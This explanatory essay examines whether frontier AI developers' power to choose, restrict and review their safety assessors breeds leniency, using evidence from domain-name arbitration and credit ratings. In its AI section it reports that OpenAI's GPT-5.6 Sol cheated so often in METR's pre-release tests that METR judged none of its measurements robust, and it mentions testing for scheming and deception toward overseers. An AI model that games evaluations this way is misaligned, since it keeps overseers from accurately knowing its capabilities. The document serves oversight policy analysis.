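# When AI developers choose their own safety assessors: evidence from domain-name arbitration and credit ratings

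## Who chooses and pays the organisations that assess AI safety?

In a third-party assessment of AI, an organisation outside the developer judges an AI system or the developer's safety practices. The developers discussed here are the companies that train and release the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Assessors look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for signs that a model would deceive the people overseeing it. Governments, customers and insurers have few other ways to check what a company says about its own product, because much of the relevant detail is confidential.

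Anyone may test a model that is already on sale, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside assessments rely on public products and public information. To assess a model before release or use confidential records, an assessor needs permission from the company, which decides who gets access. Often no law requires the company to give anyone access, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out. An assessor that hopes to be invited back therefore has a reason to be lenient.

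AI alone offers little evidence on whether assessors are lenient toward the developers who choose them, because the practice is only a few years old and much of it is secret. Two older markets provide decades of data on how arbitrators and rating agencies behave when an interested party chooses them. Since 1999, trademark owners who want to take an internet domain name from its holder have been able to choose among competing arbitration bodies. Since the 1970s, bond sellers have mostly chosen and paid the agencies that rate their bonds. Bond sellers, like AI developers, choose their own examiners, but in a domain-name case the accuser chooses who decides the dispute.

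### Evaluators, auditors and certifiers

An evaluator tests a model. An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against evidence. A certifier declares that a product or company has met a written standard. People in the field often use these words loosely, and "assessor" here means any of the three.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, does both testing and auditing. Its evaluators run models through long software tasks to see what they can do unaided. In an audit in May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a written argument by Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The reviewers read non-public material that Anthropic supplied and judged that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion.

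Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, calls testing "fact generation" and reviewing "evidence analysis", and doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ so much. Readers also have to trust auditors and evaluators about different things. Outsiders can't retrace an auditor's reasoning when it relies on company secrets, while an evaluator's result may rest on test questions that the evaluator keeps private.

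Brundage and colleagues say a full audit should rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims, and its systems and practices, using deep access to non-public information. They describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and other assessors, who would gain from more demand for audits, but METR is also critical of its own early work. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work on those models consisted of informal pilots, in which it lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

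Certifiers need an agreed standard to certify against. In August 2025, the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledged in *Third-Party Assessments* that testing for frontier capabilities had no technical standards. Certification is much more familiar in information security, where assessors themselves seek it to reassure the companies whose secrets they handle.

### One assessment from start to finish

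On 26 June 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time. On the same day, METR (2026) published a summary of the tests it had run on the model before the announcement.

The process began when OpenAI decided to have outside testing and invited METR. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as normal practice, with developers choosing when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go, based on what seems most likely to yield useful results. The developer also decides what kind of work the assessors do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some outside assessors run their own tests, others review the company's methods, and specialists test a model on tasks from their own fields.

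OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, by training it further. It asked assessors to review its experiments instead of running their own, because few organisations outside the big laboratories had the necessary equipment. That is a fair reason, and OpenAI did change its final procedure in response to the review and gave reasons where it rejected a recommendation. But OpenAI still chose the question that the assessors would answer. The Forum also counts hiring experts to extend a developer's own testing team as third-party assessment, although such work is hardly a check at all.

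An assessor that the developer hasn't invited can do much less. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. METR carried out the other three without company involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen whose weights anyone can download. An assessor can test a closed model after release, but Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on the commercial version can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Any harm from the release may also have begun by then.

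For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access through an online interface to the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and a technical guide for assessors. On the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose, this was still "black-box" access, in which an evaluator can question the model and read its output but cannot inspect its internal workings. The Forum advises giving assessors only the minimum information they need. Companies have good reasons for caution, since leaks could help competitors or attackers, but an assessor with shallow access is more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

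The time assessors get varies at least as much. Charnock and colleagues found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than twenty working days. Apollo Research, a private assessor, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a launch. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to give evaluators "appropriate" time, access and information, but the code does not specify what that means in practice.

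METR used its own set of software tasks, but OpenAI influenced the test conditions. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to include at least a baseline run with Codex, its own harness, which is the software that gives a model tools and tracks its progress through a long task. Such choices can change the result substantially. OpenAI cites a British test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI's advice here favours finding more capability, which should make a model look more dangerous. This is the opposite of leniency, although a high score also helps to advertise the model.

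GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR did not consider any of the resulting measurements robust. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond existing ones, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR took no payment. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, but this promise doesn't cover whom it chooses for later assessments.

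METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its draft before METR could post it. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was for confidentiality and intellectual property, and that METR changed none of its conclusions or its tone as a result. It was free to publish anything based only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR called the exercise an excellent step forward, but warned that the public should not treat it as robust formal oversight.

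Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Assessors need written approval before they publish research from the work, although one excerpt exempts results from generally available versions of a model. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which is a broader review than METR understood it to be in June 2026. A developer and its assessor might well disagree about what is accurate.

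The public can see little of how developers use this power. Lucas Sato of METR did list what the organisation had removed from its report on GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said that none of it affected the conclusions. His account is useful, but it comes from one of the two parties to the agreement, and readers cannot confirm it without seeing the missing passages.

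Assessors' findings often reach the public through the developer as well. OpenAI includes summaries of outside assessments in its system cards, the documents it issues with new models, and lets some assessors publish fuller accounts after review. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol among the organisation's contributions to system cards.

A developer that disliked an assessor's work could restrict it without replacing the assessor. It could allow three days for the work instead of three weeks, withhold the version of the model without safeguards, ask a narrower question or refuse permission to publish. Brundage and colleagues describe present arrangements as bespoke contracts on terms that the public rarely sees, with developers able to influence timing, scope and publication. They want standard terms to prevent shopping, in which a company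 picks the assessor most likely to give the result it wants. Those terms would also have to cover access and publication, or a company that gave up its choice of assessor could keep most of its influence over the assessment.

Shopping for assessors would also be hard to detect. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), when METR works on unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer it is dealing with. This rule protects the access METR depends on, but it also means that outsiders cannot count the assessments that a developer turned down, cut short or kept private.

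### Where the assessors' money comes from

Most of METR's income comes from donations. METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its supporters include the philanthropic funding initiative The Audacious Project, several foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. No developer could ruin METR by withdrawing a fee, but any of them could stop inviting it to carry out assessments. Assessors differ in how much they depend on developers in this way. Shlegeris says that losing official relations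 with developers would be a nuisance for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it believes evaluators deserve proper compensation. It specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investment from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

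Apollo's position has since become more commercial. It once relied on philanthropy, including a $2,178,700 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended (*Apollo Research General Support*). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised money from investors and was setting up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, first to companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. Some of those customers could be developers whose models Apollo also tests. The published norms bar grants and investment from such companies, but not sales to them. Apollo has reserved one board seat, and will reserve a second as the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. Philanthropy still pays for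 its governance work and some of its research.

Government institutes do not need developers' fees. Britain created its AI Security Institute to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are, and the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. Yet the publicly funded institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did Apollo, which normally charges for its work.

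The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. A 2026 executive order added a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release. In August, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) released a letter in which five Democratic senators complained that the administration's standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque. Lawmakers have also begun to propose a formal role for private auditors, Whitford (2026) reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*.

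"Voluntary" may understate the government's influence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the June launch. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government.

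## Why would the power to choose make an assessor lenient?

Markets in which clients choose their assessors can produce lenient results even if every assessor is honest. A client can commission several assessments and publish only the most favourable, which is one form of shopping. Clients can also gradually leave strict assessors, so that lenient ones carry out most assessments. Only catering, in which an assessor softens its judgements to win or keep clients, involves dishonesty.

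Economists developed most of the theory for credit ratings. A bond's issuer sells it to borrow money, and a rating agency grades how likely the issuer is to default, or fail to repay.

### Shopping among honest assessors

Suppose three unbiased assessors score the safety of the same system, and each score equals the truth plus an independent random error that follows a bell curve. The highest score will be, on average, 0.85 standard deviations (the usual measure of how large the errors are) above the truth. A developer that publishes only that score will therefore overstate its system's safety on average, even though every assessor is honest.

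| Assessments commissioned | Average error of the best score, in standard deviations | Chance of at least one pass, if each audit gives a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 66% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |

The last column shows the same idea for a pass-or-fail audit. If a system has a 30% chance of passing any one audit, its chance of failing three in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Its chance of passing at least one is therefore about 66%.

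These figures assume that the assessors make their mistakes independently. Assessors who use the same public tests, or rely on the same documents from the developer, will share many of their mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best of three scores is only about 0.42 standard deviations too high, half as much as before. The developer then gains less from shopping for an assessor, although the scores still contain the shared mistakes.

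The gain from shopping also depends on how much honest assessors disagree. Issuers had been paying for credit ratings since the 1970s, yet for most of that time agencies raised more ratings than they lowered, which would be surprising if the original ratings had been inflated. Skreta and Veldkamp argued in 2009 that shopping had little effect until the assets became complex. Honest agencies will give a simple bond much the same grade, so an issuer gains little by asking all of them. If their errors have a standard deviation of one point, the best of three scores is on average 0.85 points too high, but with a standard deviation of ten points it is 8.5 points too high. Evaluations of AI models look more like the complex case, since changing the token budget or the harness can alter a model's score substantially.

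A reader who knows that developers shop for auditors can partly correct for it. Suppose that half of all systems are safe, and that an honest audit passes 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. If each developer commissions one audit, a system that passes has a 75% chance of being safe. Now suppose developers can try up to three auditors and report only a pass. Nearly all the safe systems get a pass, but so do 66% of the unsafe ones, and the chance that a system with a pass is safe falls to 60%. A reader who assumes each system had only one audit will still put it at 75%. Someone who could see that a particular system had failed two audits before passing the third would put the chance at about 6%.

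Secrecy about abandoned assessments therefore causes most of the harm, and it causes some even when everyone is fully rational. In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) modelled rational investors and an issuer that can buy ratings from two honest agencies and choose which to publish. If investors know which agencies the issuer approached, it cannot gain by hiding a rating, because they will assume that a missing rating is as bad as it could be. Any issuer with a better rating than that will publish it to avoid the suspicion, so issuers end up publishing every rating.

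This reasoning fails when the approaches are secret. An issuer with one published rating may have bought only that one or hidden another. Investors lower their price to allow for both possibilities and are right on average, but they overpay in some cases, and issuers can profitably sell them projects that should not have gone ahead. Secrecy can also leave issuers worse off. They cannot prove that they didn't shop for ratings, so they pay the agencies for more ratings than anyone needs.

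### How clients drift towards lenient assessors

Clients can also make a market more lenient by leaving an assessor that gave them a failing assessment. For example, two assessors might start with half the market each and clients of the same quality. In every round, the strict assessor fails 40% of its clients and the lenient one fails 20%, and every client that fails goes to the other assessor next time.

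After one round, the strict assessor has kept 60% of its clients and gained 20% of its rival's, which leaves it with 40% of the market. After another round it has 36%. Its share, *s*, settles when as many clients leave as arrive, so 0.4*s* = 0.2(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 1/3. The average failure rate in the market falls from 30% to about 27%, although neither assessor has changed its standard.

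That is a small effect, but one very lenient assessor can make it much larger. Suppose a third assessor enters the market and fails only 5% of its clients, and that each client who fails switches at random to one of the other two assessors. The newcomer ends up with 73% of the market. The average failure rate settles at about 11%, compared with 22% if the three had kept equal shares. If only half of the failed clients switch, the market takes longer to reach the same final shares, as long as that fraction is the same for every assessor.

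Clients leave a strict assessor for a lenient one only if their customers treat every assessor's pass alike. If customers know which assessor is strict and will pay more for a product it has passed, good clients have a reason to stay. Switching may also be difficult, since a new assessor has to learn about the product from the beginning. Without such obstacles, a strict assessor can lose business quickly. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 press report that the share of commercial mortgage deals rated by Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, fell from 75% to 25% after the agency raised its standards. One figure from one market can't rule out other causes, but the fall is far steeper than in the two-assessor example. Issuers could get an indication of their rating before committing to an agency, so they didn't have to wait for a bad result and switch in the next round.

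*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes testimony that Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, gave to the American commission that investigated the financial crisis. Kolchinsky said that while running his unit he had been able to refuse only one especially questionable deal, and that the banker then got the desired top ratings with another agency's help. An agency that loses business this way can accept the loss or lower its own standards.

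### When assessors soften their judgements

Lawyers call it forum selling when courts and arbitrators cater to the party that chooses them. *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes* (Klerman, 2016) applies the idea to domain-name cases. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) works out when catering is profitable for rating agencies.

In their model an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency's research gives it an imperfect signal of which it is. The agency names its fee, does the research and shows the issuer the rating it proposes. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish. It will never buy a bad rating, which would only lower the price of the investment, so an agency that honestly reports a bad signal earns nothing. If the agency reports a good rating instead, it collects the fee but takes a risk. Should the investment default, investors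 will discover the lie and ignore the agency's ratings from then on. Leniency pays when

*extra fee > chance of exposure × future profit lost.*

Suppose an assessor can earn an extra $1 million by being lenient but would lose $20 million in future profit if anyone found out. Leniency is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 5%, the point at which the expected loss equals the $1 million gain. At a 3% chance the expected loss is $600,000, and at 10% it is $2 million.

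An agency can charge issuers more for leniency when some investors are trusting. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, so they learn nothing from its ratings if it always inflates them. Trusting investors take the ratings at face value and buy more at a high price. The issuer gains from this, and the agency takes part of the gain as a fee. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these investors may be responding to their own incentives rather than being foolish. For example, a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on how the investments perform has little reason to question a rating.

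Large clients have a similar effect. If one client can offer or withhold $5 million instead of $1 million, leniency is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. In the years before the crisis, the rating agencies' business was concentrated among a few clients. Bolton and colleagues cite an official sample of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by a pool of other debts, in which eleven arrangers accounted for 92% of the deals built on subprime mortgages. According to Griffin and colleagues, Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, testified that such firms were "more than willing to use the threat of dropping an agency" to get their way.

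One obvious remedy is to pay the assessor in advance, whatever it finds. In the model, this removes the reason to inflate a rating, but the issuer can still hide a bad one, so shopping for ratings continues unless every rating has to be published. Bolton and colleagues also warn that an agency paid in advance may do as little work as possible. They add that repeated dealings between an issuer and an agency could restore the agency's incentive to please the issuer. The same problem limits what OpenAI's promise to pay assessors regardless of their results can achieve.

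Competition doesn't reliably help either. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies can serve the market worse than one, because an issuer that can choose between two ratings has more chances to hide the worse one from trusting investors. This result requires enough trusting investors to make hiding a rating worthwhile, and two honest agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. If issuers had to buy both ratings, the agencies would have no reason to inflate them, and investors would benefit from a second opinion. In this model, the harm comes more from letting the issuer decide which ratings to buy than from the number of agencies.

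### When a pass brings a legal benefit

Regulators have used credit ratings to decide how much capital a bank must hold as a cushion against losses. When the rules let a bank hold less capital against a highly rated bond, the bank saves money by buying that bond, even if it doubts the rating. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Harris, Opp and Opp, 2010) studies how this affects a rating agency's incentives.

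A rating agency ordinarily sells information, and nobody will pay much for a grade they don't believe. But once the law rewards a high grade, issuers will also pay for its legal effect. In the model of Harris and colleagues, a modest reward can make ratings more or less informative. If the reward is large enough, the agency makes more money by giving up costly research and handing out high ratings.

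Legal benefits also reduce how much an assessor loses when its reputation is damaged. Suppose that $15 million of the $20 million in future profit in the earlier example comes from clients who need a pass to satisfy a rule and would keep buying one after a scandal. Exposure then costs the assessor only $5 million. Leniency is now profitable at any chance of exposure below 20%, up from 5%, so a 10% chance no longer deters it. Such rules may also make readers more trusting. Bolton and colleagues point out that managers who are allowed to buy only highly rated investments have less reason to ask whether the rating is deserved.

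The state could reverse this effect by withdrawing its approval from lenient assessors. An assessor that needed a licence to sell any passes would again have the full $20 million at stake, and perhaps more if the licensing rules kept competitors out and made its business more profitable. The state would still have to discover the leniency and be willing to close down an assessor that many companies relied on.

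### The case that reputation keeps assessors honest

Rating agencies have long replied that the need to protect their reputation keeps them honest. Cole and Cooley formalize this argument in *Rating Agencies*, with a model in which ratings are valuable and reputation keeps them sound even though issuers pay for them. Some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal every rating they buy, but Cole and Cooley mainly criticize regulators' reliance on ratings.

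The argument has force, because a pass is worth buying only if people believe it, and an assessor that sells undeserved passes damages that belief. The penalty can also be severe. Bolton and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, which collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron. They note that nothing similar happened to the rating agencies after the financial crisis. For an assessor that lives on donations, as METR mostly does, donors are a further check, since they can also withdraw their support.

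Reputation only works if people find out that an assessor was lenient. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can always tell whether the agency lied, which they admit is "somewhat extreme". A lenient assessor can usually blame bad luck or imperfect methods, and it may well be telling the truth. Where failures are rare, years may pass before anyone has reason to check whether an assessor was lenient.

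The assessor must also value its future income enough to stay honest. Bolton and colleagues tested this with a two-period version of the model. In the last period, the agency has no reputation left to protect, so it always inflates its ratings. The only penalty for being caught in the first period is therefore the loss of the second period's fees. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the agency stays honest in the first period only if it values the later profits at 20 times the present ones.

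That balance changes with the state of the market. In a boom, fees are high and few investments default, so leniency earns more and is harder to detect. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro add in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the value of a reputation also depends on competition for skilled analysts and on expectations about the future. Toward the end of a boom, an agency may expect little new business, so it has less to lose by damaging its reputation.

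*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models a rating agency that is tempted to be lenient on complex products. Concern for its reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from other sources. Otherwise, it rates honestly until its reputation is good enough, then exploits that reputation by inflating ratings. A record of honest work is therefore weak evidence about what an assessor will do once most of its income depends on a few complex products.

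### How to tell the mechanisms apart

A rising pass rate could result from shopping, migration or catering, or from improvements in the products. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs records for each assessor, preferably including assessments that the client abandoned.

Migration, in which clients move to more lenient assessors, is the easiest mechanism to detect. Each assessor's pass rate for comparable clients stays the same while the lenient ones gain market share, and most clients who switch have just failed. If a strict assessor's pass rate begins to rise as it loses clients, it may have started relaxing its standards to attract clients.

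A back-check, in which someone else measures the same thing again, can distinguish shopping from catering. It has to cover abandoned assessments as well as published ones, because published results will look too favourable in either case. Once the abandoned assessments are included, honest assessors' errors balance out, but a catering assessor's errors still lean toward the client.

When abandoned ratings are secret, researchers have to look for indirect signs of shopping. Griffin and colleagues compared products that had one rating with products that had two. If agencies keep to their standards and issuers publish only good ratings, a product with one rating has probably failed to get a second good one, so products with two should default less often. Among the top-rated slices of CDOs, those with two ratings defaulted more often, which is evidence against shopping among honest agencies as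 the whole explanation. For ordinary corporate bonds, however, Kronlund's *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that new bonds tended to carry ratings from agencies that were generous to that particular company, especially if the bond had only one rating. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale.

The most direct sign of catering is an assessor departing from its own method when a rival is more lenient. Because the agencies had published their criteria, Griffin and colleagues could compare the rating that an agency's model implied with the one it gave. A departure may be legitimate if the analysts knew something that the model left out, in which case the products that benefited should later do better than the model predicted. If the agency was only matching its competitor, they should do worse, and the agency should eventually downgrade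 them.

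## What happened when trademark owners could choose their arbitrator?

Domain-name arbitration decisions are public and show which organisation handled each case, who decided it and who won. These records provide much of the evidence an investigator would need to tell shopping from catering.

The system dates from the rush for internet addresses in the late 1990s. Anyone could register an unclaimed name ending in .com, .net or .org for a small fee. Some people registered the names of well-known companies, hoping to sell the companies those names or divert their customers, a practice known as cybersquatting. Some companies also used legal threats to try to take ordinary words such as "prince" and "pike" from people who had registered them first.

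### How a domain-name case works

In October 1999 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the private nonprofit that manages the domain-name system, adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). ICANN requires every company that sells .com, .net or .org names to write the policy into its contracts, so anyone who registers such a name agrees in advance to arbitration.

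A trademark owner who objects to a registration is the complainant, and the holder of the name is the respondent. To win, the complainant must prove all of the following:

- The name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
- The respondent has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
- The respondent registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

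The policy gives examples of bad faith, such as registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner at a profit. But the list is open-ended, so the panelists who decide cases have a lot of discretion.

The complainant may file its case with any provider (an organisation that ICANN has approved to administer disputes), and the respondent has no say in the choice. *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services* (Kesan and Gallo, 2005) describes the four early providers. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, had written the report that the policy was based on. The National Arbitration Forum, or "the Forum", was American, and most of its arbitrators were retired judges. eResolution was based in Quebec. The CPR Institute, which large corporations had founded, charged much more than the others and received about 1% of the cases.

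The complainant also chooses between one panelist and three, according to *Evaluating the Uniform Domain Name*, a guide from Harvard's Berkman Center. The complainant normally pays the whole fee, but if it asks for one panelist and the respondent insists on three, the respondent must pay half the fee for the larger panel. In 2000, that half was between $1,100 and $1,500 at the three busiest providers for a case about one name.

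When a case has one panelist, the provider alone chooses that person. For a panel of three, each side can name three candidates, and the provider usually appoints one from each list (GigaLaw, *8 Facts About 3-Member Panels in UDRP Cases*, 2016). The provider then sends both sides five more names and appoints the third panelist from those five.

The respondent has 20 days to answer. One who doesn't is in default, but that should not decide the case. The panelist still has to judge, from the complainant's account alone, whether the complainant has proved its claim.

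Hearings are rare. Caslon Analytics' *the UDRP*, a 2002 overview, adds that a panel should normally decide within 14 days of its appointment. The panel can cancel the registration, transfer the name to the complainant or dismiss the complaint. The company that registered the name for the respondent carries out the decision after ten days unless the respondent has gone to court.

### The first 621 decisions

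Mueller's *Rough Justice*, one of the first statistical studies, came from Syracuse University about a year after the system began. It compared the three providers with enough cases, using 621 decisions from December 1999 to June 2000.

| Provider | Cases decided | Complainants lost | Fee for one name | Average time | Complainants from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 320 | 18% | $1,000 | 45 days | 60% |
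| The Forum | 252 | 19% | $750 | 37 days | 92% |
| eResolution | 49 | 49% | $750 | 55 days | 63% |

Complainants lost far more often at eResolution than elsewhere, and few of them filed there. The loss rate comes from only 49 decisions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 63%, but even the low end is double WIPO's rate. Price doesn't explain eResolution's small share of cases, because it charged less than WIPO, the same as the Forum for disputes over one name, and less than the Forum for two or more.

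A complainant's country strongly influenced where it filed. Of the 167 complainants from outside the United States, 77% chose WIPO, while nearly all of the Forum's complainants were American. But nationality can't explain eResolution's small share of cases. Its mix of American and foreign complainants was close to WIPO's, yet only 7% of American complainants chose it, compared with 42% who chose WIPO.

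Mueller then used a multinomial logistic regression to estimate how a case's outcome, the complainant's country and whether the decision took at least 40 days were each related to which provider handled the case. With the other two factors held constant, the odds that a case was at eResolution rather than WIPO were about four times as high if the complainant lost as if it won (95% interval 2.2 to 7.8). The complainant's country made no clear difference between those two providers. When the Forum was compared with WIPO, the odds that a case was at the Forum were one-eighth as high for a foreign complainant as for an American one, and the outcome made no clear difference.

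Mueller writes that this "proves that forum shopping does exist to some degree", but the regression does not support so strong a claim. Complainants chose a provider before their cases were decided, so the outcome of a case cannot have caused the choice. The regression does establish that neither eResolution's speed nor its complainants' nationality explains why complainants lost more often there. Showing that complainants avoided eResolution because of its loss rate would require evidence of what they had heard about the providers when they filed.

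The timing also raises doubt about how much eResolution's past decisions explain its low share of cases. It had about 10% of cases in the first two months of 2000, when it had hardly any record to put complainants off, and between 4% and 9% in each month from March to October. Something other than past decisions must have kept its share low at the start. It joined slightly later than its two main rivals and was less well known than WIPO. Complainants may also have guessed how it would rule from its list of panelists. *New Weapon Against Reverse Domain Name Hijacking*, a news report from the period, mentions that several law professors had signed up with it, and law professors were among the best-known critics of broad trademark claims.

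### How a provider can influence the result

A provider can favour complainants even when every panelist is sincere. It doesn't decide cases and cannot properly tell panelists how to rule, but it chooses who is on its list and, when a case has only one panelist, who hears it. Suppose half of a provider's panelists find for the complainant 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. If the two halves share the cases equally, complainants win 80%. If the provider sends four-fifths of the cases to the more favourable half, complainants win 86%, although no panelist has changed their views.

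The choice of panelist could change the result. Mueller describes an angry customer of Quirk, a car dealership, who registered quirkautos.com and seven similar names for a site criticising the business. The dealership filed three complaints with the Forum, which assigned each to a different panelist. Two panelists transferred the names to the dealership, and the other dismissed the complaint because the site was legitimate criticism.

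In *Fair.com?* (2001), Michael Geist, a law professor in Ottawa, examined all 3,094 decisions up to 7 July 2001 for signs that providers were using this power. Complainants won 83% of the cases before a single panelist but only 60% of those before three, where the provider has less control over who decides. The Forum had 135 panelists, but six of them decided 512 of its 966 single-panelist cases, and complainants won 94% of those 512.

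In his email announcing the study, *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased* (2001), Geist added that at least two panelists with a reputation for favouring respondents had received none of WIPO's 1,629 single-panelist cases. Mueller, who was also on WIPO's list, likewise reported that he sat only when a respondent asked for him. Kesan and Gallo later counted 327 people on that list. If WIPO had assigned its cases at random to a list of that size, each panelist would have received about five, and the chance of a particular panelist receiving none would have been below 1%. About two of the 327 would still have received none by chance, so the finding suggests bias only if these two panelists had their reputation before the cases were assigned. In practice, WIPO did not assign cases at random, since it tended to match panelists to the complainant's language or country.

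The concentration of cases at the Forum is more striking, but it could have an innocent cause. Geist's later figures imply that Forum complainants won 98% of undefended cases and 69% of defended ones. At those rates, complainants would win 94% of a panelist's cases if about 86% of the cases were undefended. The provider appoints the panelist after the deadline for a response, so the Forum could have sent undefended cases to a few people who worked quickly. But this is only just possible, because at the overall default rate of 54%, the six panelists would have needed to receive more than four-fifths of all the Forum's undefended cases.

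WIPO's record also complicates the argument, because complainants won nearly as often there as at the Forum even though WIPO spread its work much more widely. It had 104 panelists who had each decided at least five cases. A provider doesn't need a small group of favourites to produce that result if most people on its list take a similar view of trademark rights.

Panelists may also have had motives other than money. Scott Donahey, a WIPO panelist who wrote the first UDRP decision, told GigaLaw that he had hoped his ruling would show people the advantages of the UDRP over an expensive lawsuit. That is a reasonable aim for a new system, and it need not have affected who won. But the system had to attract only complainants, because respondents had no choice about using it.

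### Were the cases comparable?

A difference in win rates could come from the cases rather than the people deciding them. Critics of Geist's first study said that undefended cases explained the whole difference. A respondent who knows he is a cybersquatter has little reason to spend money on a defence, and complainants win nearly all undefended cases.

Geist (2002), in *Domain dispute bias goes from bad to worse*, answered this with 4,332 decisions. After Geist removed the 54% in which respondents defaulted, complainants won 70% of the remaining cases at WIPO and 69% at the Forum, but only 50% at eResolution. They also still won more often before one panelist (68%) than before three (46%). The larger sample matters because Mueller's early data included only 23 defended cases at eResolution, 11 of them won by respondents, which was too few to rule out chance.

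When respondents filed no defence, complainants won 98% of cases at the Forum and 92% at WIPO, but 79% at eResolution. The quality of the defence can't explain this gap, so either eResolution's panelists demanded more proof or its complainants had weaker claims. *Success by Default* (Mueller 2002) reports that the Forum's decisions regularly stated that a respondent's silence "permits the inference" that the allegations are true. That reasoning makes the burden of proof very light, which suggests that the providers' panelists did approach these cases differently.

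eResolution's complainants did have weaker claims on average. Mueller found that only 63% of the complaints there relied on a registered trademark, compared with 78% at the Forum and 86% at WIPO. Across all providers, panelists dismissed 15% of complaints that relied on registered marks and about 32% of the others. If every provider had applied those average rates to its own mix of cases, complainants would have lost about 21% of the time at eResolution and 17% at WIPO. The mix therefore accounts for about four percentage points of a gap that was 20 points or more. The kind of trademark is a crude measure of a claim's strength, and eResolution's cases may have been weaker in ways that Mueller's database did not record, but those other weaknesses would have to be large.

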